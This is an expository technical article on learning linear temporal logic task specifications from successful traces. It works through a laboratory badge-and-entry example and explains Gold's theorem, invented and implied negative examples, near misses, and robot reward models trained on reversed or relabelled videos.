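# Invented and implied negative examples when learning task specifications from successful traces

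## Why successful traces alone do not determine the task

Specification learning infers a precise, formal statement of a task from records of actual runs. Engineers who verify software, hardware or robots need such statements because a verification tool can only check a system against written requirements. Writing them by hand is slow and error-prone, and *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck for the whole field. Learning specifications from examples would remove the bottleneck if the examples held enough information.

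Successful traces alone often do not determine the task, because they fit many specifications, including one that allows any behavior. Yet the examples that people can collect are nearly all successes. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that a failing medical device may injure a patient and a failing self-driving car may hit a pedestrian, so nobody causes such failures just to collect examples. When a system's inner workings are hidden, an observer can record what it does but not what it would never do. People who show a robot how to do a job also normally do it properly.

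### Traces and temporal formulas

A trace is a finite record of one run. It describes each step with propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false at that step, such as "the visitor enters the laboratory". Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into the study of programs in 1977, adds operators that relate one step to another, and four of them matter here.

| Operator | Reading |
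|---|---|
| F p (eventually) | p holds at this step or at some later one |
| G p (always) | p holds at this step and at every later one |
| X p (next) | there is a next step, and p holds at it |
| p U q (until) | q holds at this step or a later one, and p holds at every step before that |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step, so a formula with no temporal operator concerns only that step. In *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) define F p as "true U p" and G p as "NOT F NOT p", which leaves X (next) and U (until) as the only basic temporal operators.

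Suppose a visitor to a laboratory must show a badge before entering. Each visit lasts three steps, and at each step the visitor does exactly one thing: show the badge (b), enter the laboratory (e) or wait (w). Three choices at three steps give 27 possible traces. Using one letter per step is a simplification, since in general several propositions may hold at once. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) adopts the same simplification and notes that it is a legitimate special case of the logic.

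The intended formula accepts exactly the traces the demonstrator would count as successes. Here it is F e AND (NOT e U b), which means that the visitor enters at some point, but not until the badge has appeared. Six of the 27 traces satisfy it: bbe, beb, bee, bew, bwe and wbe. The trace bww fails because the visitor never enters. The trace ebe fails because the visitor first enters before any badge has appeared, even though a badge and another entry follow.

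The learner sees two demonstrations, bew and bwe. Of the 25 traces it does not see, 21 are failures and four are successes, and nothing in the data shows which are which.

### The learning problem with and without failures

In the usual version of the problem, the learner receives two lists of traces, P (positive, the successes) and N (negative, the failures). A formula is consistent if it accepts every trace in P and rejects every trace in N. Neider and Roy define the task as finding a smallest consistent formula. If the formula could be any size, the task would be trivial, because one could record the first step at which each success differs from each failure and join these observations with AND and OR. The resulting formula would classify all the given traces correctly, but it would only restate the list.

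Neider and Roy measure a formula's size by counting its distinct subformulas, which gives the intended formula size six. Bathie and colleagues count every occurrence of a symbol, which gives seven because e appears twice.

Take away N and half of the definition goes with it. The learner now has to find the smallest formula that accepts every success, and the formula "true", which accepts every trace whatsoever, always qualifies. No formula is smaller. Neider and Roy call learning from positive examples "an inherently ill-posed problem" for this reason. (In the laboratory example "true" has one equal, the bare formula b, which also has size one and fits because both demonstrations happen to start with the badge. A demonstration of wbe would eliminate it.)

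The formulas that fit bew and bwe include these five, listed with the number of traces each accepts:

| Formula | Traces accepted | Error |
|---|---|---|
| true | 27 | accepts all 21 failures |
| F e | 19 | accepts 13 failures, such as eww |
| F b AND F e | 12 | accepts 6 failures, such as ebw |
| F e AND (NOT e U b) | 6 | none |
| b AND F e | 5 | rejects the success wbe |

The first three are too broad. The last is too narrow because it requires the badge at the first step, which excludes a visitor who waits a moment before showing it.

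Many more formulas fit both demonstrations. A formula such as b AND X (e AND X w) describes a single trace completely, and OR can join any number of these formulas, so every set of traces has a formula of its own. There are 2^25, or 33,554,432, sets that contain both demonstrations. Each correct label on an unseen trace halves that number.

Once the learner has a shortlist of formulas, some labels rule out more of them than others. The failure ebw, in which the visitor enters before showing the badge, eliminates all three formulas in the table that are too broad. It is a near miss, a failing trace that differs from a success in one small respect. The failure www eliminates only "true". No failure can eliminate b AND F e, because that formula already rejects every trace that the intended formula rejects. Only another success, wbe, can eliminate it. Successes rule out formulas that are too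 narrow, but the learner needs failures to rule out those that are too broad.

One or two correctly labeled failures still do not determine the task. Given bew and bwe as successes and ebw as a failure, a learner that searches for the smallest consistent formula returns b. This formula accepts nine traces, including bww, in which the visitor shows the badge and then stands outside.

More computing power does not help with any of this, because a faster search given only successful traces still returns "true". Mascle and colleagues studied formulas built from F, G, X, AND and OR, and proved that finding a smallest one is NP-complete for most combinations of these operators, even when traces use only two or three letters. This means that no known method is fast on every instance. Practical tools have nonetheless improved a great deal. Bathie and colleagues tested their program Bolt on more than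 15,000 learning tasks and found it over 100 times faster than the previous best on about 70% of them, but those tasks supply both successful and failed traces.

### Gold's theorem

Adding more demonstrations to these two may not be enough to determine the task. E. Mark Gold showed in "Language identification in the limit" (1967) that, for many families of tasks, even an unlimited supply of successful demonstrations does not guarantee that a learner will eventually identify the right one.

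Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the simplest form of the argument. A language, in Gold's sense, is any set of strings, and here it can stand for the set of traces that a task permits. The learner receives an endless sequence of permitted traces, in any order and possibly with repeats, in which every permitted trace appears at least once. After each trace, it guesses a set. It identifies the task if it eventually guesses the right set and never changes its guess again, even if it can't detect when this has happened. Gold's theorem is that no learner can identify every language in a class from positive examples alone if the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language.

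For any learner, the proof builds a sequence of traces on which that learner fails. Suppose, leaving the three-step limit aside, that a visitor waits some number of times and then shows the badge. One possible rule permits at most one wait, another at most two, and so on, and a last rule permits any number. The sequence repeats b and wb until the learner answers "at most one wait". It then adds wwb and repeats all three traces until the answer changes to "at most two waits", then adds wwwb, and so on. If the learner never gives the expected answer at some stage, that stage's traces repeat forever, which is a complete presentation of that stage's rule, and the learner has failed to learn it. If the learner always gives the expected answer, every number of waits eventually appears, so the sequence is a complete presentation of "any number of waits", but the learner changes its answer infinitely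 often and never settles.

Johnson is careful about what follows from the theorem, since many people have misread it. It concerns classes of languages, not how complicated any one language is. Any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that guesses it every time. The theorem holds for every learner, whatever its memory, strategy or built-in bias. A bias towards small or strict formulas may lead to the right answer on some tasks in a class the theorem covers, but it will then lead to the wrong answer on others.

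A learner can identify far more when it sees failures as well as successes. Gold's abstract, reproduced in the *Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography*, contrasts two ways of presenting a language: a "text", which lists only its members, and an "informant", which labels every string as in or out. Learners can identify the large class of context-sensitive languages from an informant, but from a text they cannot identify even the much smaller class of regular languages (those that a machine with finitely many states can recognise). Roy and colleagues note that this negative result for texts also applies to temporal formulas over finite traces.

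A learner might go through all formulas in a fixed order and always answer with the first one that fits the traces seen so far. If those traces include both successes and failures, every wrong formula ahead of the intended one is eventually ruled out, either by a success it rejects or by a failure it accepts. With successes only, no trace can rule out a formula that is too broad, so a learner that reaches one before the intended formula stays on it forever.

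Even when every trace is labelled as satisfying or violating the specification, the choice of formula can still depend on the learner's order of preference. In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, ten Cate, Fisman, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) asked when a finite list of labelled traces excludes every formula but one. Over finite traces of any length, it almost never does, and if the operators include U, some formulas have no such list. For example, p agrees with "p, or p after n steps" on every trace of n steps or fewer, so both formulas fit the list if n is at least the length of its longest trace. Ten Cate and colleagues also proved that, for a suitable learner with a fixed order of preference, every formula of the logic has a finite list of labelled traces from which the learner will choose it.

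In its strict form, Gold's theorem does not apply to the laboratory visits. With 27 traces there are only finitely many possible tasks, and *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) notes that finite families are always identifiable in the limit. The learner can answer with the set of traces seen so far, which will be correct once all six successes have appeared. After only bew and bwe, however, that answer rejects bbe, beb, bee and wbe, and the learner cannot tell whether its list is complete. Real demonstrators stop after a handful of runs, so the shortage of data is more of a practical obstacle than the theorem.

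Recent theoretical work has tried to get around Gold's result by setting the learner an easier goal. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner can keep producing new, valid members of a language in many cases where it cannot identify the language. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that a generator only has to stay inside some safe part of the language, while identification requires the complete boundary. A robot that only needs to produce acceptable visits could therefore keep to bew, but a specification needs the boundary because people also use it to judge runs that somebody else produced.

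### Invented negatives and implied negative evidence

If the task depends on failures and none are available, the learner's designer has to supply them, or a substitute, by making an assumption. This assumption can take two forms.

An invented negative is a specific trace that someone labels a failure by assumption, when no one has judged it. For example, someone might assume that swapping the first two steps of a successful visit makes it fail. Swapping them in bew gives ebw, which is a failure and a very useful negative example. But swapping them in bwe gives wbe, which the intended formula accepts, so labeling wbe a failure creates a wrong negative.

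A single wrong negative rules out the intended formula if the learner must obey all its labels. A consistent formula must reject every trace in N, but N contains wbe, which the intended formula accepts. Further demonstrations of bew or bbe cannot make the intended formula consistent again, while the too narrow b AND F e fits all four labels. If the demonstrator later performed wbe, the same trace would be in both lists and no formula would be consistent, which would at least reveal the mistake.

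Learners can relax the demand for perfect agreement. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) defines the task as finding the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen fraction of the traces. With two demonstrations and the negatives ebw and wbe, the intended formula misclassifies one trace in four, so a tolerance of 25% allows it again. The learner still does not choose it, because the formula b is smaller and classifies every trace correctly. A tolerance of 50% allows "true" again as well.

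Implied negative evidence is a reason to prefer formulas that exclude more traces, and it comes from an assumption about the demonstrator. Suppose the visitor acts deliberately and wastes no effort. If the order of badge and entry did not matter, it would be something of a coincidence that the badge came first on both visits. The repeated order therefore counts against F b AND F e, but it does not label ebw, or any other particular trace, a failure.

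Such evidence comes in degrees, so mistakes are easier to correct than with a label, but it can still mislead. The badge came at the first step on both visits, which by the same reasoning favours b AND F e over the intended formula. A single demonstration of wbe would refute this narrower formula without creating a contradiction, but the learner will see one only if the demonstrator happens to wait first, which may never happen.

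A program's use of negative traces does not show which form the assumption takes. Roy and colleagues generate negative examples during their search to guide it towards the narrowest formula of a given size, not to represent what a demonstrator would call a failure.

Researchers have tried invented negatives, implied negatives and several mixtures of the two. They have labelled random walks and edited traces as failures, trained models to judge robot success using altered recordings of successful runs, and treated everything unobserved as forbidden (the closed-world assumption). They have also compared the demonstrator with random behaviour, asked how likely success would be by chance, and treated behaviour more efficient than the demonstrator's as forbidden. Others conjecture failures that would make the demonstrations less surprising, or prefer the narrowest formula and the tightest thresholds.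 Some work aims to find and correct wrong negatives afterwards.

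## Random walks and edited traces labelled as failures

The most direct way to supply the missing failures is to generate traces and label them all as failures. This takes a few lines of code and gives the usual two lists, one of successes and one of failures, so any existing learner can run on the result. Some generators build traces from scratch at random, on the assumption that most random behaviour accomplishes nothing. Others edit a demonstration, which should make it fail if a competent demonstrator had a reason for every step.

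### How the generators work

The crudest generator chooses each event independently and with equal probability. For the laboratory visits, it draws b, e or w three times, so all 27 traces are equally likely. It discards any trace that matches a demonstration and adds the rest to N, the list of failures.

A random walk needs an environment, such as a game or a simulator. The generator puts the agent in its starting state, then repeatedly picks an available action at random and lets the environment compute the result, until the episode ends or reaches a step limit. The resulting traces are therefore all possible in that environment. If the laboratory door stayed locked until someone showed a badge, uniform sampling would still produce the trace ebw, but a random walk never would. An agent that moves at random among hazards usually hits one of the nearest, so the traces show many failures close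 to the start and few close to the goal.

Edits begin with a successful trace. The generator can substitute one event for another, delete an event, swap two events or truncate the trace. From bew, putting a wait in place of the entry gives bww, deleting the badge gives ew, swapping the first two events gives ebw, and stopping after one step gives b. (Deletion and truncation only make sense if visits may last fewer than three steps.)

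The generator can check each random walk or edited trace before labelling it if the environment is a game with rules for winning and losing, or if somebody has already written the correct formula. Otherwise, the failure label is an assumption, and the trace is an invented negative.

### How often the labels are wrong

Four of the 25 undemonstrated visits are successes: bbe, beb, bee and wbe. A negative drawn at random from the 25 is therefore wrong 16% of the time. A learner receives a list of such negatives. Ten draws, with repeats allowed, contain at least one wrong negative with probability 1 − 0.84^10, or about 83%, and one is enough to rule out the intended formula unless the learner tolerates some errors.

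Edited traces do worse than random walks. The two demonstrations, bew and bwe, each have three events, and each event has two possible replacements, which makes 12 single-event substitutions. Four of them produce successes (beb and bee from bew, bbe and bee from bwe), so a third of the edits are wrongly labelled as failures. This happens because one event in each demonstration is a wait (w), which has nothing to do with the task, so the visit still succeeds whatever replaces it.

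A larger set of actions lowers the error rate of random negatives but not that of substitutions. If the visitor could do any of ten things at each step, there would be 1,000 possible traces and only 27 successes, so fewer than 3% of random negatives would be mislabelled. Substitutions would still be mislabelled a third of the time, because the wait would still be one step in three. Their error rate depends roughly on how much of each demonstration is incidental.

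The next table gives the counts for each generator. A failure "tests the order" if the visitor enters and then shows a badge.

| Generator | Traces | Successes among them | Failures that test the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the undemonstrated traces | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| Substitute one event | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Delete one event | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Truncate after one or two steps | 4 | 1 | 0 |
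| Swap two events | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The last row leaves out two swaps, which turn the demonstrations bew and bwe into each other by exchanging their last two events. A generator that compares its output with the demonstrations will discard both results, but only because the demonstrator happened to perform both. If bew had been the only demonstration, the generator would have labelled bwe a failure.

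Wrong negatives also push the learner towards particular false rules. If it must treat all 12 substitutions as failures, it has to reject beb, bee and bbe. In all three, the visitor never waits. One formula that fits every label is b AND F e AND F w, which requires the visitor to show the badge first, to enter, and to stand idle for at least one step.

If the correct formula is known, it is easy to check whether an edit to a trace is harmless. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) describes how to alter traces so that they still satisfy a given formula. The method converts the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads one event at a time and moves between a few states, and replaces an event only if the replacement leads to the same state. In the paper's example, a manual check before any automatic check breaks the rule, but a phone call elsewhere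 in the trace can be replaced with another activity that the rule does not mention. A specification learner can't use this test because it doesn't have the formula yet.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* takes the opposite view of small edits, treating them as possible corrections because the recording itself may contain errors. It measures the Hamming distance between two traces, the number of places where a proposition is true in one and false in the other, and treats every trace within a small distance of a demonstration as a possible correct version of it. With a bound of two, bww would count as a possible correct version of bew, since they differ only in whether the visitor enters or waits at the second step. The trace alone doesn't show whether such a change produces a failure or corrects a recording error.

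Edited traces can safely be labelled as failures when there is only one right answer. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training a model to write specifications of computer programs, takes correct pairs of inputs and outputs and has a language model propose wrong outputs that a weak specification might let through, such as numbers that are off by one. Because the programs are deterministic, each input has exactly one output, and the program would never produce any of the altered pairs. A bug in the program would still corrupt the labels, because they are based on what the program actually does. The labels are also safe in one family of benchmark tasks that Bathie and colleagues use, where the negatives are copies of a single positive trace with a few bits changed. The goal there is only to separate two lists, so there is no intended task for the labels to misrepresent. A laboratory visit can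 be done properly in six ways, so an edited trace of one may still be correct.

### Near misses

Even a correctly labelled failure may give the learner very little information. The formula b alone rejects 17 of the 21 failures. If the learner receives five correctly labelled failures drawn at random, there is a 35% chance that b rejects all five. A learner looking for the smallest consistent formula would then return b.

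This gets worse as the number of possible actions grows, for the same reason that the labels get safer. With ten possible actions, most random traces lack a badge, an entry or both, so F b AND F e rejects 97% of the failures even though it ignores the order.

*Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021) reports the same problem in an experiment where the labels were correct. The researchers generated random target formulas over three propositions and used each one to label traces. When they used only random traces, the learners "reliably found shortcut solutions", formulas that separated the positive traces from the negative ones without capturing the target. Including a characteristic sample, a set of traces chosen to identify the target formula, made the results much more reliable. Each task had 500 positive and 500 negative traces, so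 a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the shortcuts.

A near miss such as ebw is much more useful than a typical random failure, because it differs from the success bew only in the order of the first two events.

The idea of learning from near misses goes back to Patrick Winston's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, which dates from 1970. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, go through its best-known lesson, in which a program learns what an arch is from scenes of children's building blocks:

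1. The first scene is an arch. The program stores a description of it as a network of objects and relations: two upright blocks, a third block on top, and which block supports which.
2. In the second scene the uprights touch. The program compares the two networks and finds that contact is the difference. A teacher tells it that this is not an arch, so it marks contact between the uprights as forbidden.
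3. In the third scene the uprights no longer support the top block. The teacher again says that this is not an arch, and the program marks support as required.
4. In the fourth scene the top block is a wedge instead of a brick, and the teacher says that this is an arch. The program looks for the smallest class it knows that contains both bricks and wedges, and concludes that the top can be any prism.

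Four examples are enough because each new scene differs from the first in one main way, which must explain its label. The method depends heavily on the teacher. Minsky and Papert warn that the choice and order of examples affect the learned concept, and that a bad order could put the program "irreparably off the track". The program also needs to know in advance which differences matter most, for instance that support and contact matter more than colour.

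An automatic editor could have produced all three of the later scenes by changing one thing about the first, but it could not have known that two of the changes ruin an arch and the third does not. Had it labelled the wedge scene as a failure too, the program would have learned that the top of an arch must not be a wedge. Winston's near misses worked because a person who knew what an arch was had judged every one of them. An edited trace with an assumed label has the form of a near miss, but nobody has judged it. A wrong label on such a trace does more harm than one on a random negative, because it leaves the learner with only one explanation, which is false, while a random negative often differs from the demonstrations in several ways and so leaves several possible explanations.

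### Which edits can reveal which rules

Suppose a perfect judge now checks all 12 substitutions, so every label is correct. The learner has five successes (bew, bwe, beb, bee and bbe) and seven different failures. The smallest consistent formula is b AND F e, which is too narrow. The formula F b AND F e, which is too broad, also fits all the labels.

The labels can't rule out the broader formula, F b AND F e, because none of the seven failures has an entry before a badge. Replacing one event in bew or bwe either leaves a good visit or removes the only badge or the only entry. Deleting an event or truncating the trace has the same effect. More edits of these kinds would not help, since the list of 12 substitutions is already complete. One correctly labelled swap, ebw, is enough to eliminate the broader formula.

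Deleting an event tests whether the task needs it, swapping events tests whether their order matters, and truncating the trace tests whether the ending matters. The edits described so far would probably not reveal a limit on how long a visitor may wait, because that takes an edit that inserts extra waits. Whoever chooses the list of edits is therefore guessing what sort of rule the demonstrator follows, and the edits don't test any rule outside that guess.

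The result also depends on the demonstrations. If the visitor had shown the badge again after entering, the trace would have been beb. Replacing the first badge with a wait would then give web, in which the visitor enters before showing a badge, so an ordinary substitution would have tested the order.

A learner can also choose its test traces as it goes. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) searches for traces on which two candidate formulas disagree. If the candidates are F b AND F e and the intended formula, the search must return one of the six traces that test the order. This finds an informative trace, but someone still has to say whether it is a success.

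### When a finite set of labels settles the formula

A well-chosen set of labels can sometimes rule out every formula but one, so any learner must return the right answer, however it ranks formulas. Ten Cate and colleagues show that whether such a set exists depends on which operators the formulas may contain.

One of their examples is the formula p AND X p, which means that p holds now and at the next step. Three traces of two steps each are enough:

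| Step 1 | Step 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| p | p | success |
| nothing | p | failure |
| p | nothing | failure |

Both failures are near misses, since each removes p from a single step of the success. Without the first failure, X p would also fit, and without the second, so would p. The three labelled traces single out p AND X p if formulas may contain only X and AND, but not if they may also contain OR, because then (p AND X p) OR q also fits for any proposition q that never occurs in the traces.

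Ten Cate and colleagues checked every combination of the standard operators to see which guarantee that each formula has such a set. For finite traces with at least two propositions, only six maximal combinations with a temporal operator give this guarantee, and all are small. The most useful one allows AND, X and "at some later step". None includes both AND and OR. None includes U either, so no such guarantee covers the laboratory rule once visits can be of any length.

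A finite list of traces cannot always single out a formula, even when formulas use only AND and the ordinary F. For example, F (p AND q) means that p and q hold together at some step. A rival formula requires only that p holds at some step, then q at the same step or later, then p again, and so on for n rounds. To rule out this rival, the list needs a failing trace in which p and q alternate for at least n rounds without ever holding together. Since n can be arbitrarily large, no finite list rules out every such rival.

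One way around this is to label patterns instead of single traces. Ten Cate and colleagues call these schematic examples. For F (p AND q), the pattern "anything, then a step with both p and q, then anything" is labelled success, and the pattern "any number of steps, each of which lacks p or lacks q" is labelled failure. Every finite trace matches one or the other, so together they determine the formula completely.

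The laboratory rule needs three patterns. Successful visits consist of any number of waits, then a badge, then anything, then an entry, then anything. Of the 21 failing visits, 13 match a pattern with an entry before any badge, and the other eight match a pattern with no entry. Labelling three patterns is far less work than labelling 27 traces one by one, but a person who can state and label the patterns correctly has practically written the specification already. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that schematic examples are enough for formulas built from AND, OR and "at some later step". They suspect, but have not proved, that such examples are not enough for the full logic.

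### Two formula miners from 2026

In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) generate both kinds of negative trace. Their miner learns temporal formulas about numbers, such as board coordinates, as well as true-or-false propositions. They tested it on Blackjack and three other small games from a standard collection. In FrozenLake, an agent has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. In CliffWalking it has to go around a cliff, and in Taxi it has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place.

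For the three grid games, a search program finds the shortest route to the goal and adds random detours to produce varied successes. The failed episodes come from random walks and from deviations off the successful routes. The rules of the game determine whether an episode failed, so labelling it requires no assumptions.

Correct labels did not prevent crude formulas. In FrozenLake the miner often returned only "eventually reach the goal", the smallest formula that separates the successes from the failures. Since a failed episode never reaches the goal, this formula rejects every possible failure without mentioning holes. Kouteili and colleagues fixed this by having the miner find two formulas, one about what must eventually happen and one about what must always hold, each of which has to separate the successes from the failures by itself. This works if every failure breaks some rule that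 must always hold, as falling into a hole does. If a random walk merely ran out of time, the miner would have to find a spurious rule to exclude it.

With two successes and two failures, the second formula was "never move up", which separated the four traces perfectly. Kouteili and colleagues then built a controller, a program that plays to satisfy the mined formulas, and it walked straight down into a hole. They added this fall to the failures and ran the miner again, which produced a rule to avoid two of the three holes. The next controller fell into the third, and that failure led to the correct rule. These new failures were so informative because each came from acting on the current wrong formula, so that formula necessarily accepted it.

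The main tests measured how often such controllers won on 50 boards they had not seen. In FrozenLake, controllers trained on one fixed board with four successes and four failures won 24 times. With eight of each they won 42 times, and with 12 of each they won all 50. The comparison methods imitate successful play and use no failures, and the best of them won 42 times after 1,000 demonstrations. Taxi controllers also won on all 50 boards after training with 16 traces of each kind.

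In CliffWalking, controllers trained on one fixed board won 17 times out of 50 (34%), whether the miner saw four traces of each kind or 20. The training board had a cliff one row high, and the miner learned that the agent must stay off the bottom row except at the two ends. That rule is correct for the training board but fails where the cliff is two or three rows high. No walk on the training board could have revealed the mistake. When Kouteili and colleagues varied the boards during training, four traces of each kind were enough to win on all 50.

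Blackjack needed a different definition of failure, because a player can play correctly and still lose. Kouteili and colleagues chose three known strategies, the simplest of which is to take cards until the total reaches 17, and counted any departure from the chosen strategy as a failure, so they could again check every label. After training on the largest sets, the controllers followed their strategy in all 50 test hands and won 22, 24 or 25 of them, depending on the strategy. If hands had been labelled by who won, many correctly played hands would have counted as failures. However, a winning hand that departs from the strategy still counts as a failure, so these labels are unsuitable for learning how to win.

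Much the same team built a second miner, described in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026). It learns GR(1) formulas, a restricted type that engineers use for hardware and robot controllers. Each formula states that if the environment behaves as assumed, the system does what it guarantees. The team took 120 published specifications and generated 20 positive and 20 negative traces for each. A constraint solver built half of each group from the source specification, so the labels for that half are correct by construction. These positives satisfy the assumptions and the guarantees, while these negatives satisfy the assumptions but break at least one guarantee.

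The other half of the traces came from random sampling, and many of them violate the assumptions. Kouteili and colleagues do not state how they labelled these traces. The formula applies to the system only if the assumptions hold, so a trace in which the environment breaks one satisfies the source specification regardless of what the system does. Labelling such a trace as negative would be a mistake.

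Within a three-minute limit, the miner found a formula for 98 of the 120 specifications, including all 60 that were originally in GR(1) form. All 98 formulas were realizable, meaning some controller could satisfy each one whatever the environment did. A formula counts as a solution if it separates the 40 traces, so neither number measures how often the miner recovered the source specification. Kouteili and colleagues do not report how well the formulas agree with the originals.

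The results of a competing miner, ATLAS, suggest that separating the traces was often easy. When it could use any temporal formula, ATLAS found one for 51 specifications. Twelve of these formulas were unrealizable and the rest were trivial, such as a single proposition that must eventually hold. For a buffer that serves 20 senders, the entire formula was that sender 16 eventually makes a request. The new miner avoids such formulas because its template requires both assumptions and guarantees. Both miners worked from the same kind of failures, so the improvement came from restricting the formulas.

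## Robot success judges trained on altered recordings of success

Robotics also uses edited traces, but there the trace is a video and the specification is a neural network. A robotic reward model takes a video of a robot and an instruction in plain language, such as "pull the drawer out", and returns a score for how well the robot fulfils the instruction. With a threshold on the score, the model accepts or rejects each run as a formula would, but people cannot read the rule it applies. Engineers use these models to filter recordings, detect failures and train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries different actions and learns to repeat those that score well.

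Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations used as training data, also consists mostly of successes. A network trained only on successes can fit them by giving every video the maximum score, just as the formula "true" fits any set of successful traces. If the network has to score each moment of a video, it can raise the score as time passes, regardless of what the video shows.

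### Playing the video backwards

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a network to estimate progress at every frame. In a demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T, so the score should rise steadily to 1.

The training program imitates a failure by stopping a demonstration at a random frame and playing the preceding frames backwards. If the robot had just grasped a cup, it now appears to drop the cup. The targets also reverse, so if a 16-frame video stops at frame 10 and rewinds four frames, they climb to 10/16 and then fall to 6/16. The program does this to 80% of the training videos. It also pairs 20% of the training videos with an instruction from a different video and sets their targets to zero throughout.

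The main tests used Meta-World, a robot arm simulator. The network trained on five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. For 17 other tasks, Zhang and colleagues collected failed, nearly successful and successful runs from controllers that were still learning, so these failures were not edited recordings. They then removed the reversed videos from the training data and repeated the tests. In the correlations below, 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

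| Test | With reversed videos | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking failed, nearly successful and successful runs (correlation) | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Average score gap between neighbouring groups | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Ordering the frames of unseen demonstrations (correlation) | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Ordering the frames of training demonstrations (correlation) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reversal clearly helped with failures. The last row is a warning about testing on successes, since both versions look perfect there.

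An hour of practice using the scores raised a real two-armed robot's average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. However, a human supervisor watched for success, which ended the attempt and earned a large bonus. The result shows that the scores are useful guidance, but not that they can be used to tell when a task is done. Zhang and colleagues decided against using a score threshold for this because the range of scores varies between new tasks.

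### Changing the instruction or cutting the video short

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to grade whole runs from 1 to 5 by their final state. A grade of 1 means no relevant change, 2 a small change, 3 good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, 4 a single minor miss, and 5 complete success. Every demonstration from Open X-Embodiment starts with a 5.

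One way to get lower grades is to keep the video and change the instruction:

1. GPT-5 mini, a model from OpenAI, receives one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. The same model plans four ways in which the video could fall short of a new instruction, one for each grade from 1 to 4.
3. A smaller language model writes the four instructions.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the set against the grading scale. If it finds an inconsistency, the program generates a new set.

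For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" would get partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, but "clean the pot on the stove" would get none.

The other way keeps the instruction and cuts the video at an early, middle or late point. The shortened videos also get grades from 1 to 4, after a similar check. Lee and colleagues add real attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot controllers on tasks they choose themselves. This brings the total to 45,072 training examples.

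They trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. On 2,831 test examples, the larger model was off by 0.665 grades on average, compared with 0.892 before this training. A robot arm that learned from that model's grades went from 5% to 50% success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person judged success instead, the arm reached 75% and 90%.

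To find out what the altered examples contribute, Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller model without them:

| Training examples | Average error, whole test set | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any altered examples | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model needs the altered examples, since RoboArena covers only one type of robot. The first column of errors is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the low-graded test examples outside RoboArena are also successes with a changed instruction or an early cut. The column therefore largely measures whether a model recognises the same alterations it trained on. On RoboArena's real failures, the altered examples made almost no difference, but all three versions had also trained on real RoboArena failures. The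 experiment therefore doesn't show whether alterations would help on a robot for which no real failures exist.

### When the altered recording is still a success

Each alteration rests on an assumption about the task, which the laboratory visits can test if each letter stands for one frame of video:

| Alteration | From bew | From bwe |
|---|---|---|
| Play the whole visit backwards | web, failure | ewb, failure |
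| Play two steps, then go back one | beb, success | bwb, failure |
| Stop after two steps | be, success | bw, failure |

Complete reversal works well here because both reversed traces have the entry before the badge. ReWiND uses partial reversal, which turns bew into beb. The targets would be 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The drop at the end is wrong because the rule only requires the visitor to enter at some point, so the visit succeeds at the second step and nothing afterwards can undo that. The drop would be right if the rule required the visitor to be inside at the end.

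Some robot tasks require a lasting result, while others only require an action. A cup has to stay on its plate, but a robot that has rung a bell has finished, whatever its arm does next. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* when they label real robot videos by hand. They remove credit for a placement that must last if something undoes it, but keep credit for a required action after the robot moves on. Partial reversal treats every task as if its result must last. This is safe for opening a door, since a door that swings shut is no longer open, but wrong for stirring a pot, which looks much the same forwards and backwards.

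Some reversed videos also show things that can't happen. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is harmless because a robot will never produce such a video. The greater worry is that the network learns to recognise backward motion instead of lost progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that when a robot really drops an object, the motion runs forwards in time.

Changing the instruction mislabels the video as a failure if it also fulfils the new instruction. The visit bew fails "enter twice" but satisfies "enter at some point", which is weaker than the original rule. ReWiND's training procedure picks mismatched videos at random and doesn't check for this. Its real-robot tasks include "Put the orange cup on the red plate" and "Move the orange cup from the left to the right". If the plate is on the right, one video can fulfil both instructions, but its training target for the second would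 be zero.

Lee and colleagues are more careful in RoboReward, where the prompts forbid instructions that are easier than the original, follow from it or are already satisfied at the start. But the same model plans and checks the failures, so it may repeat its own mistakes. A person reviewed every example in the test set with the model's reasoning on screen, and the researchers discarded those the person rejected. They don't report how many they discarded, which would have given an estimate of how often the training labels are wrong.

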